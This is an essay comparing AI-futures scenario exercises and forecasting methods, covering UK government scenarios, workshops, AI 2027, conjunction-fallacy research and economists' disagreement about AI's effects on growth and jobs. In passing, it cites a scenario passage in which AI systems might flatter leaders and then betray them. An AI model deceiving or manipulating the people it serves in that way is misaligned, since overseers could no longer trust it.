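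Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of AI progress with two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, then chose five of the 30 resulting combinations. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The staff removed sets containing pairs or triplets of answers that clashed and grouped the rest into about ten stories. The final version has five scenarios, arranged only by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete.

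None of these groups was looking for the most likely futures. Cass-Beggs and da Mota favored extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. Three of their five scenarios include superintelligence by 2030. In two of those, people manage to control it, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider highly unlikely. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which anyone can download a powerful model and nobody misuses it on a large scale. It considered such futures plausible but thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. The number of scenarios that end in trouble therefore doesn't show how likely trouble is.

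None of the three sets of scenarios includes probabilities. The Government Office for Science argues that more data and calculation cannot resolve uncertainty this deep, so it is better to prepare for several futures. But a minister who spends £1 billion on a program that is useful in only one scenario is implicitly judging that scenario likely enough to justify the spending. Karger and colleagues made such judgments explicit by asking for the probability of each premise.

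Premises about AI also go out of date quickly. The British government published its 2023 scenarios only in April 2025. In the Centre for Future Generations' slowest scenario, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026 and general-purpose agents struggle with long tasks, but the time horizons METR measures were actually doubling every 3.6 months at that time.

The new British scenarios may face the same problem. In their middle trajectory, AI in 2030 can complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. If METR's 27-hour horizon kept doubling at the same rate, it would reach a working month, or about 170 hours, in less than ten months. The Government Office for Science warns that such tests don't measure messier work. Still, a department that waits until 2030 to see which trajectory is happening would probably be too late.

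### Same AI, different job markets

The British scenarios score six uncertainties from 1 to 5. A score of 1 is the low end of what is plausible for 2030, so even AI that scores 1 for capability is substantially better than today's. "Distribution" is high when many companies and countries can build or use the best systems, and "security" is high when AI does what its operators intend and criminals gain little from it.

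| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labor displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The most useful comparison is between the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, because their AI is almost the same and can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, new jobs appear, and unemployment stays stable. The economy could grow by up to a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year.

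In Transformation Economy, most firms automate the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the displaced workers find new ones. Unemployment rises to recession levels. Much of the profit goes abroad because two American companies dominate the market, and weaker consumer spending cancels nearly all the growth that AI would have brought. The office gives no unemployment rate, but if AI replaced a tenth of the workforce and half of those people were still looking for work, unemployment would rise by about five percentage points.

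These two stories show that the same capability can plausibly lead to very different job markets, but not which outcome is more likely. Labor displacement is one of the six scores combined to make each scenario, so high displacement in Transformation Economy is an assumption. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists had to forecast displacement. The office acknowledges that the effect of automation on productivity and growth is uncertain, and the government is doing further modeling. The 2026 update separated displacement from adoption, so that a scenario could have heavy use of AI and few job losses.

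The Centre for Future Generations took nearly the opposite view. It considered making job loss, defined as a rise of at least five percentage points in US unemployment because of AI, a core question, but decided against it because it judged that job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are. It likewise treated rapid uptake as a result of capability, competition and safety. If the comparison between the two British scenarios is right, this approach leaves out much of what economists disagree about, though the centre added more on how AI would affect major economies after reviewers commented on the drafts.

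### Where the politics is detailed and where it is thin

The British scenarios deliberately omit any policy response by the UK government because departments use them to test policies. If Transformation Economy already included a rescue package for displaced workers, a department couldn't tell what its own package would add. But the omission means that the unemployment in the scenario is what would happen if ministers did nothing, and ministers facing a recession would almost certainly respond.

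Foreign governments are more active. In Take-Off, the United States combines its leading AI companies into a public-private partnership. Its closest intelligence allies, including Britain, get access to the best systems several months after it does, and the public gets access later still. In Transformation Economy, AI is the decisive political issue in Britain by 2030, with large protests and populist parties campaigning against it, but the scenario ends without an election or a law.

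The Ottawa workshop went further into political causes and effects than the other three exercises. One group discussed a world in which a single American company or government controls a superintelligence. They thought a rival might attack before the gap became too wide, possibly with nuclear weapons. They also considered struggles within the United States, from the government seizing the company to a military coup. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, participants concluded that the belief that a country had reached superintelligence could cause a conflict whether or not it was true. This claim is useful because a government could act on it by planning how to verify such rumors.

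Participants also doubted that superintelligence would solve the world's problems, because many persist for lack of political will, not ideas. In the scenario where AI stops improving, they expected lost jobs to cause unrest just as AI made it easier for individuals to carry out attacks. Security officials are well placed to see that connection. But participants were much vaguer about ordinary politics. They anticipated "massive job losses" and campaigns for a universal basic income without estimating how many jobs would go or whether any legislature would fund it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommended income support among other policies, which they chose for their likely effectiveness without considering political feasibility.

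The Centre for Future Generations provides the best evidence that outside reviewers improve political forecasts. Its staff had assumed that an AI race between governments would lead to open conflict. Reviewers argued that the countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote an ending for each outcome, keeping the same AI premise. The centre treated a public backlash as a background influence and left it out of its nine core questions. It defined a backlash as over 70% of Americans, Europeans and Chinese wanting to stop AI progress entirely. Its stories are therefore stronger on relations between states than on voters.

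The Metaculus workshop was the only one of the four to put numbers on political questions. Participants forecast whether more than ten companies or governments would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. Their forecast was 51% or 68%, depending on US hardware policy. To make such questions answerable, they had to define vague terms. A "moderate catastrophe", for example, had to prompt a public statement of concern from a senior leader of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Participants also saw little chance of meaningful early action by the US government (Aldred, 2023, *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*). Only five or six people answered the average question, so one or two people changing their minds could move a median.

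The same workshop produced a story in which countries agree to a lasting pause in AI development after terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians. The story correctly has OpenAI developing GPT-5 in mid-2025, but it was badly wrong to have China at least five years behind and still unable to match GPT-4 when the pause begins. The Government Office for Science notes that by 2026 China led the world in models that anyone can download. The group had to explain how a pause could last, which is much easier if China is weak. The *AI 2027* team had the same difficulty with its slowdown ending.

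Sarma and colleagues want AI forecasting to draw on more disciplines. They name econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology, complex systems researchers and people who study organizations, but not political scientists. The omission is odd because their review also recommends planning for a range of political and diplomatic conditions.

### Turning scenarios into decisions

The British government leaves much of the task of working out consequences to the departments that will use the scenarios. The Government Office for Science encourages each policy team to ask what a scenario would mean for its own area, and provides the capability trajectories separately so that teams can write their own versions of the scenarios. An education department could use the Transformation Economy scenario, in which entry-level hiring has collapsed, to consider what a university careers service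 would do.

The office suggests that teams use the results to test a policy in all five futures, to check whether a plan still works after an unexpected shock, or to work backwards from the future they want to the steps they need to take now. It reports that departments have already used the earlier set to test policies.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide policies into "no regrets" actions, such as protecting computer systems from attack, which help in most futures, and "necessary bets", such as international limits on how far societies automate, which matter mainly in one. They recommend starting on both because the cost is modest compared with the danger. But almost any spending looks modest next to human extinction. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of argument, taken to extremes, can justify nearly any precaution, and scenarios without probabilities give little basis for rejecting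 it.

Sarma and colleagues propose conditional questions instead, in which forecasters estimate how AI progress would differ under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements. They argue that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening is of little use to a minister, because it doesn't show whether a given action would change that chance. The condition in these questions is a policy, whereas in premise-based forecasting it is a level of AI capability. For most economic decisions a minister needs both, as in "What will unemployment be if AI can do all clerical work and we introduce wage insurance?"

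The Foresight Institute published two possible futures for 2035 and, to make them easier to use, worked with Metaculus to attach forecasting questions to their milestones. As the milestone dates pass, readers can see whether the world is moving towards either future.

### What forecasting systems add

Forecasting systems, most of which now use language models, could take over some of the tedious parts of these exercises. The nine yes-or-no questions at the Centre for Future Generations form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of answers. A system could estimate the plausibility of all 144 combinations within minutes, and the staff could spend their time on the estimates that looked wrong. It could also write twenty continuations of a scenario when a team has time to write only two.

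A system could also point out contradictory answers while the economist was still in the room and remembered the reasoning. Karger and colleagues had to email participants about such answers after the survey.

Language models drafted most of the RAND review in late 2025 from outlines by the lead researcher. The human authors report that this let a small team work faster, but they had to correct references to nonexistent papers, misattributed quotations, outdated facts and overconfident claims over dozens of rounds of revision. They saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction, though they worried that different models might share blind spots.

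Outdated facts are a particular danger in this field because a model trained mostly on text from before 2026 may underestimate the AI that a premise describes, just like the economist who remembers an old chatbot. Taking the median of a hundred answers from the same model doesn't help much. It removes random variation but keeps any mistake that all the answers share.

Metaculus runs regular tournaments that compare AI forecasts with those of its human users. A good result is evidence of skill on questions that resolve within months, but weaker evidence of skill at forecasting unemployment in 2030 under a given premise. For now, an AI system's conditional forecasts are most useful as a check on human forecasts.

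A more basic objection is that people learn from running the exercise, so automating it would lose much of the benefit. The officials who went to Ottawa may have to handle a real AI crisis, and they have now spent a day working through a simulated one with people from other agencies and AI companies, which a written summary can't replace. Similarly, players in the *AI 2027* war games came up with the lie detectors. Forecasting systems are best used before and after the meeting, and participants should write down their own forecasts before they see the systems'.

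### A procedure, worked for one question

The following procedure combines the best features of these exercises. It takes two days and needs a moderator and about a dozen people, with equal numbers of AI specialists, economists and political scientists. The example question is whether Congress will create a new benefit for workers who lose their jobs to AI. All the numbers in the example are invented, and the table shows the group's final results.

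| Premise for the end of 2028 | Chance of premise | Unemployment exceeds 7% | Law passes if it does | Law passes if it doesn't | Law passes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest AI | 30% | 15% | 25% | 3% | 6% |
| Strong AI | 50% | 30% | 40% | 5% | 16% |
| Very strong AI | 20% | 60% | 60% | 10% | 40% |

1. **Write a question that anyone could score.** The group settles on: "By December 31, 2030, will the US enact a law that pays at least $10 billion a year in cash to workers whose jobs were automated?" An extension of ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't count.

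2. **Have the AI specialists write the premises.** Modest AI does day-long office tasks but needs a person to check each one. Strong AI can do nearly everything that bookkeepers, paralegals and customer service staff do. Very strong AI can do any job done on a computer. Each premise also gives the cost of the AI, how often it makes mistakes and what robots can do. The date is the end of 2028, which leaves two years for firms and Congress to react.

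3. **Let the other groups question the premises.** An economist asks whether Strong AI is legally allowed to sign tax returns. The moderator rules that this is a matter of adoption, so the economists will have to forecast it. Another asks about price, and the AI specialists agree on a tenth of a human's wage.

4. **Estimate the chance of each premise.** The AI specialists do this separately and in private, and the moderator averages their answers.

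5. **Have the economists forecast the economy.** For each premise, they estimate the chance that unemployment will exceed 7% at some point in 2029 or 2030. They write down how many jobs they expect firms to automate and how many displaced workers they expect to find other work, so that others can see whether they reasoned from the premise.

6. **Have the political scientists forecast the law.** They look up how often Congress has created new benefits when unemployment was high, and how long it took. They then estimate the chance of the law with and without high unemployment. Their figures rise with the strength of the AI, because they think voters are more likely to support the benefit if they blame AI for the job losses.

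7. **Swap and revise.** The AI specialists look for economists who assumed weaker AI than the premise describes. The political scientists tell the AI specialists how likely the government is to restrict AI before the end of 2028, and the AI specialists adjust the chances of the premises if necessary. Everyone may then revise their own forecasts once.

8. **Combine the answers and test them.** For Strong AI, the chance of the law is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%. Weighting all three rows by the chance of each premise gives about 18%. A forecasting system checks the sums and varies the inputs. If Very strong AI is twice as likely and Modest AI correspondingly less so, the answer rises to 24%. If Congress is only half as likely to act when unemployment is high, it falls to 10%. The group therefore spends its last hour on Congress.

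9. **Publish the forecasts and keep score.** The group publishes its numbers and reasons, along with some early signs to watch for, such as job postings for paralegals and congressional hearings on displaced workers. At the end of 2028, an independent panel decides which premise came closest to the truth. In January 2031 the group scores the forecasts in that row only.

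## The case against detailed scenarios

Some critics accept that AI may change a great deal, and soon, but object to the level of detail in these scenarios. They think a dozen specialists who spent two days combining forecasts of AI, unemployment and Congress would normally still know very little about 2030, whether they started from AI progress or from given capabilities. A forecaster may be right that AI will unsettle politics and have no idea which party will benefit, or when. Few economists in 1980 foresaw China's three decades of rapid growth, and few in 1990 foresaw Japan's two decades of stagnation.

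AI's political effects may be even harder to foresee. Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts often estimate probabilities poorly in fields where they lack background data or feedback on earlier judgments. A political scientist predicting how Congress would respond to AI that outperforms every clerk would have little of either.

The critics also think readers believe vivid stories more than the evidence warrants. They would rather governments look for plans that would work in many possible futures than act on someone's best guess.

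### How likely is the whole story?

Under the conjunction rule of probability, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. For example, there can't be more days with both rain and wind than days with rain. Each event an author adds to a scenario therefore lowers the scenario's probability or leaves it the same.

If a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely, and the steps are independent (whether one happens doesn't affect the chances of the others), the probability that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, the probability is about 1%.

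The steps of a real scenario are rarely independent, because authors usually choose later events that the earlier ones would make likely. The correct calculation therefore multiplies the chance of each step *given the steps before it*. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, the first is 80% likely, and each of the other nine is 95% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is then 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50%. So a reader can't tell how likely a scenario is just by counting its steps. The multiplication guarantees only that the scenario is no likelier than its least likely step.

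In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applies this argument to *AI 2027*. He supposes that the story needs eight breakthroughs or political choices and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. Treating them as independent for simplicity, he puts the probability of the whole story at about one in 26 billion.

That number is tiny mostly because Marcus treats the steps as independent. If the first breakthrough has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is about one in 700. Some of the steps are also less doubtful than they looked in 2025. Marcus thought there was little chance of reliable agents that truly advance AI research by the end of that year. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours,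 so this step was late at worst. Marcus himself says that a late step moves the rest of the timeline back. His product is the chance that every step happens on schedule, which is much smaller than the chance that they all happen eventually.

A scenario's outcome can also be much more likely than the scenario itself, so showing that the details are improbable does little to show that the outcome is. Suppose a scenario in which AI pushes unemployment above 10% has a 2% chance of coming true in every detail. Unemployment might still pass 10% because of a banking crisis, or because the same layoffs happen in a different order, so the total chance of that outcome might be 8%.

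### Why detail persuades

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, although by the conjunction rule it can't be. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. The researchers asked them whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda instead of how likely it was.

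Training in statistics helped only partly. In a version that used rating scales, 36% of social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman ran a similar test on professionals at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants worked as analysts, and many had used scenarios in their jobs. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, even though both events happening cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

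Some psychologists argue that people in the Linda experiment understand "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer is reasonable. This can't explain the Istanbul result, because each analyst saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with. A more likely explanation is that an invasion supplies a reason for the suspension. People can easily judge how likely a suspension would be *after* an invasion, and Tversky and Kahneman think this higher probability raises their estimate for both events together. But the probabilities in the Istanbul experiment were all under 1%, so it is weaker evidence about scenarios that forecasters consider fairly likely.

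Detailed scenarios often give reasons for their characters' decisions. Marcus points to a passage in *AI 2027* in which the President is troubled because politicians are used to flattery followed by betrayal, and he worries that the AIs might be doing the same. The passage makes the President's later decisions easier to believe, but it is one more thing that has to be true for the scenario to happen. Marcus fears that readers who believe too much of the story will do harm, since a vivid account of a race with China may lead governments to race harder and investors to give AI companies more money.

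Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but can be highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities. They expect people who rely on scenarios to underrate outcomes that can come about in many ways, each unlikely on its own. A reader of one detailed story may therefore overestimate how likely its path is and underestimate all the others.

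They also found that people make the error much less often when they count cases instead of judging a probability. An organizer could therefore ask, "Out of 100 possible versions of 2030, in how many does Congress pass this law? In how many of those has unemployment passed 7% first?"

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on political experts. By 2003 he had collected 82,361 expert forecasts and compared them with simple statistical rules and the guesses of non-experts, according to a 2007 review in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. His book on the project, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), divides the experts into hedgehogs and foxes, an image from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply the one big thing they know to everything, while foxes draw on many sources and ideas and are less sure of themselves. Foxes made better forecasts.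 They were happy to say "maybe" and often used words like "however", while hedgehogs preferred "moreover", according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*.

Consultants who sell scenario exercises promise to cure overconfidence by making clients imagine futures they had dismissed. Tetlock therefore expected the exercises to make hedgehogs more like foxes. He had experts work through scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy, and compared the probabilities they gave before and afterward.

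The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), reports that before the scenario exercise, each expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Experts who followed a particular path in detail, such as Quebec leaving and Alberta flirting with the United States, found it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

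According to LeCompte's review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was stronger for experts on the topic than for well-informed outsiders, for scenarios of change than for the status quo, and for foxes than for hedgehogs. Adding detail also strengthened it. Hedgehogs dismissed odd possibilities, while foxes who specialized in the topic were the most affected because they were willing to take such possibilities seriously and knew enough to make them plausible.

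Hedgehogs and foxes also corrected themselves differently when Tetlock showed them that their probabilities added up to more than 100 percent. Hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes tended to keep the proportions they had reached during the exercise and scale every probability down until the total was 100 percent.

The exercise also seems to have made forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. This evidence is more limited than the probabilities that added up to 158%, which are wrong whatever happens. Canada stayed together, so anything that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to hurt accuracy on that question. If the country had split, the same exercise might have appeared to improve the forecasts.

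This could distort a political scenario about AI. Suppose a generalist forecasts the most drastic step Congress will take on AI by 2030, then writes a page about how each possibility could come about.

| Most drastic step by Congress | Before writing | After writing | After shrinking to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays displaced workers | 20% | 45% | 28% |
| Bans AI from some jobs | 10% | 35% | 22% |
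| Takes over an AI company | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| None of these | 60% | 48% | 30% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 99% (rounded) |

In the final column, the chance that Congress does none of these things has fallen by half, although the generalist has learned nothing new about Congress. This is easy to miss because the numbers add up.

Generalists are exposed to this for several reasons. Like Tetlock's foxes, they tend to weigh many forces at once. Nearly every AI scenario is also about change, and one in which Congress holds hearings and does nothing makes a dull story even when it is the best forecast. Tetlock's outsiders were less affected than his specialists, so generalists should be somewhat protected, though perhaps less so after spending weeks working out how Congress might seize an AI company. Political scientists can supply better base rates, but they can also most easily imagine a convincing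 path to any outcome. The simplest protection is to have everyone write down probabilities, and check that they add up, before anyone writes a story.

### Planning without a best guess

If detailed forecasts are unreliable, a government can plan for several futures at once. The best-known example is from the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack and other planners developed scenarios in the early 1970s. In 1972 they showed managers a future in which oil-producing countries would hold back supply and prices would jump, and the oil crisis followed in 1973. Wack wanted to change how managers saw their business, so that they would recognize a crisis early and have already thought about what to do, although admirers often cite the scenario as a successful prediction. One success at one company is weak evidence that the method works.

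Convergence Analysis, the group that held the Threshold 2030 workshop, recommends scenario planning for AI because the usual forecasting methods lack good evidence. Forecasters normally start from base rates, but no earlier society has built advanced AI. AI researchers disagree widely in surveys, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Planners can instead build scenarios from different combinations of the main uncertainties, as the British and Ottawa organizers did, and ask how a policy would do in each.

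Combining uncertainties quickly produces too many scenarios to manage. One team that Convergence Analysis describes listed 14 uncertainties with 47 possible values in total, which produced more than 15 million scenarios. The team surveyed experts about each uncertainty and used a computer to find the four scenarios that best represented clusters of their answers. Those four scenarios can therefore be no more reliable than the experts' forecasts, which scenario planning was meant to replace.

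The British Government Office for Science designed its five scenarios to avoid the question of likelihood. It says they are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each, so asking for probabilities that add up to 100% would make no sense. Karger and colleagues could ask for such probabilities only because their imagined panel had to choose one description.

But planners can't avoid probabilities entirely. Suppose a government preparing for job losses must choose between creating an agency for displaced workers and expanding ordinary unemployment insurance. The agency would be worth $10 billion if AI replaced most office workers by 2030, and would waste $8 billion if it didn't. Expanding the insurance would be worth $4 billion if AI replaced them and $3 billion if it didn't. If the government thinks mass replacement has a 50% chance, the agency is worth $1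 billion on average and the insurance $3.5 billion. The agency is the better choice only if the chance is above about 65%.

The insurance works in both futures, so the government doesn't need a precise forecast to choose it. But it does need to believe that the chance of mass replacement is below 65%, and that belief is a forecast. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, from the think tank fp21, makes the point more generally: "Every policy and strategy is a claim about how the future will transpire." Convergence Analysis accepts a version of this. It argues that few strategies will work in every scenario, so planners eventually have to decide which scenarios are likelier. It sees scenario planning as a way to find out which questions are worth forecasting.

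### What scenario writers reply

Some defenders of *AI 2027* say the critics misunderstand scenarios. In their view, a scenario is one sample from a forecaster's distribution of possible futures, written up in full because most people find a single story easier to follow than a list of probabilities. A hurricane forecaster might likewise show one simulated track out of a thousand. The real storm will take a different path, but readers still learn what such a storm does when it reaches a city.

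This is a fair defense of writing scenarios, but it doesn't quite describe how the *AI 2027* team wrote theirs. They chose what seemed most plausible at each step, whereas a random sample would contain surprises. If a story has ten independent steps, each 80% likely, an average of two will fail, and all ten will succeed only 11% of the time. A future in which the most likely thing happens every time is therefore unusual. It is also probably tidier than the real one, in which a war, a court ruling or a scandal may change the course of events.

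Another reply is that writing several branches reduces false certainty, which is true if the branches differ where the uncertainty is greatest. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they share every assumption, including the speed of AI progress, until they split in October 2027. The AI Futures Project recognizes the problem and wants to write many scenarios with different starting conditions.

Branches also need similar amounts of detail. *AI 2040* includes short alternatives to its main plan, such as Plan S, which would try to delay superintelligence by decades. In a discussion of the scenario, Kokotajlo said the alternatives have less detail and end ambiguously. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, readers will tend to find the fully written branch more believable just because it has more detail.

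The strongest defense of detailed scenarios is that writing out concrete events exposes bad reasoning that is easy to miss in general statements. The AI Futures Project gives the example of the common goal of beating China to artificial general intelligence, and quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead once it had won. The United States could sabotage the Chinese project, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of fast growth until China caught up. A scenario that continues past the victory has to include a choice among these options, which someone arguing for "winning the race" can leave open.

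The group also concedes much of the critics' case. A scenario doesn't show which details its writers are sure of, and it would be awkward to write in the middle of a story that the government takes over an AI company "with 38% probability". Writers who have described one future in detail may come to think it more likely than futures they haven't written about. The group still believes that working through a scenario reduces confusion more than abstract argument does, though it cites no experiment comparing the two.

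Readers may treat a story as a prediction even when it is labeled otherwise. Citrini Research called its memo a scenario, but shares in the companies it named fell the next day.

### Does scenario work improve judgment?

The best controlled evidence comes from the IARPA forecasting tournament, which began in 2011. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to 45 minutes of scenario training, 45 minutes of probability training, or no training. The scenario training taught forecasters to imagine new futures and draw decision trees. It also warned them against overpredicting change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, mistakes that Tetlock, a co-author, had found in the experts he studied. The probability training taught forecasters to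 start from comparable past cases and to average several estimates.

In the first year of a study by Mellers and colleagues, in which 85 questions closed, people with scenario training forecast slightly more accurately than people with no training, and people with probability training did slightly better still. They scored accuracy on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. For people working alone, the average score in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Scenario training made no difference to them in the middle of a question's life, and in the last week teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams. The researchers dropped scenario training from the second year and kept the methods that had worked best.

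Tetlock still valued imagining alternatives. In *Skillful Backward and Forward Reasoning in Time* (2015), a class for the online magazine Edge, he argued that very accurate forecasting requires thinking about the different paths events could take. This is compatible with his earlier findings if people keep track of the probabilities of the paths they imagine. But the tournament's questions stayed open for about 100 days on average and asked about defined events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office. The tournament therefore doesn't show whether spending six months on a story about 2030 makes anyone better at forecasting 2030.

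Tetlock's book also describes one clear benefit of scenario exercises. Experts tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. According to LeCompte, exercises that took them back through the conditions of the time partly corrected their memories. But when the exercises asked them to imagine alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%.

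## Do experts disagree about AI's capabilities or about its effects?

A government that wants a better forecast of unemployment in 2030 has to decide which experts to ask. If forecasters disagree because they expect different AI capabilities, people who study AI progress can help it judge who is more likely to be right. If they expect the same capabilities and still disagree, the government needs people who know how firms hire, how quickly laid-off workers find jobs and what Congress does in a recession.

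Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree mostly about AI's capabilities. Karger and colleagues tested this with their survey and concluded that the disagreement is mostly about AI's effects.

### The AI that published forecasts assume

In October, Cunningham (2025) complained in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that most academic forecasts in effect assume AI will not improve. The forecasts are based on estimates of which tasks existing AI can do, how many of those firms will automate, and how much money that will save. Cunningham knew of only two very concrete forecasts of what artificial general intelligence would do to the economy.

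A month later, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) listed 14 published estimates. The table below shows two from the low end and the two highest. The low ones come from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model. The high ones come from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and from GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI.

| Forecast | Effect on growth | What AI can do | Other assumptions |
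|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Adds 0.07 points a year | Affects 20% of US work tasks | Firms find 23% of those tasks worth automating within ten years and save 27% of the labor cost |
| Penn Wharton | Adds 0.15 points a year | Could automate at least half the tasks in 42% of jobs | Firms find 23% of exposed tasks worth automating; AI creates no new products |
| Korinek and Suh | Growth reaches about 18% a year | Every task within 20 years | Everyone still works, but wages fall by about 85% |
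| GATE | World growth reaches about 30% a year | Every task by about 2034 | Investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output |

The high and low forecasts assume very different AI capabilities. Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," in a passage quoted by Karger and colleagues. On this view, forecasters differ much less about how quickly firms adopt AI or how well AI services can replace human ones.

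Acemoglu's arithmetic gives a rough check on how much of the gap comes from assumptions about AI's capabilities. Multiplying the 20% of tasks that AI could do by the 23% of those that firms would find worth automating gives 4.6% of all tasks, and the savings on those raise productivity by 0.71% over ten years. If AI could do every task and nothing else changed, the gain would be five times as large, or about 3.6%. If firms also found every task worth automating, it would be about 15%, or 1.4% a year. The formula is meant for small changes, so these numbers aren't literal forecasts, but they are still far below 18% a year.

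Much of the remaining gap comes from different economic assumptions. Acemoglu adds up the savings on tasks that people do today. In Korinek and Suh's model, firms can keep building machines that do any worker's job, so a shortage of workers no longer limits output. Their high forecast depends on both much stronger AI and these assumptions about its economic effects.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also compares Acemoglu with Korinek. It attributes the gap between them to three questions, only the first of which is which jobs AI can automate.

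The GATE model shows how much growth forecasts can depend on economics, even with AI's capabilities given. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in the model may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks. But this depends on how much the other tasks hold back production. If a house takes 10 weeks to design and 30 weeks to build, and AI makes the design instant, a firm can produce houses only a third faster. If people could easily switch to goods that need little human work, this limit would matter much less. GATE uses a single number for the strength of the bottleneck, and forecasters can't get that number from AI research.

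The model's output is also not its authors' forecast. The lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect US growth to average 30% a year over the next ten years.

People who assume the same AI capabilities can still disagree about their effects. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy, an economist, and Besiroglu, a research scientist who worked on GATE, debated whether economic growth would break sharply with its past once AI could do most of the cognitive work that people do now.

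### Splitting the variance

The survey let Karger and colleagues measure disagreement about AI's capabilities and disagreement about its effects in the same group of people. The team fitted probability curves to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts. It had no low and high forecasts for the slow and moderate progress scenarios, so it merged the two and worked out what each economist's answers implied for the combined scenario.

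If you pick one of the two scenarios at random according to its probability, then pick an economist, then draw a growth rate from that economist's curve, and repeat this many times, you get a wide spread of growth rates. The team measured this spread by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and split the variance into four parts.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
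|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome, given the scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome, given the scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

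The first row is large because a typical economist, even assuming rapid progress, thinks growth in the late 2020s could be as low as 1.2% or as high as 5.5%. The second row reflects differences among economists' central forecasts under rapid progress, with a quarter expecting growth of 2.9% or less and another quarter expecting 4.5% or more. The third row reflects an individual economist's uncertainty about whether rapid progress will happen, such as when they give it a 14% chance. The fourth row reflects disagreement about that chance, which one economist might put at 7% and another at 20%.

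Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement. For growth in the late 2020s, disagreement about outcomes contributes about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about the odds of rapid progress. The same pattern holds for unemployment, household income and the wealth share of the richest tenth, and in every other group surveyed. AI experts disagree with one another most about participation in 2050, where disagreement about the outcome accounts for 62% of the variance.

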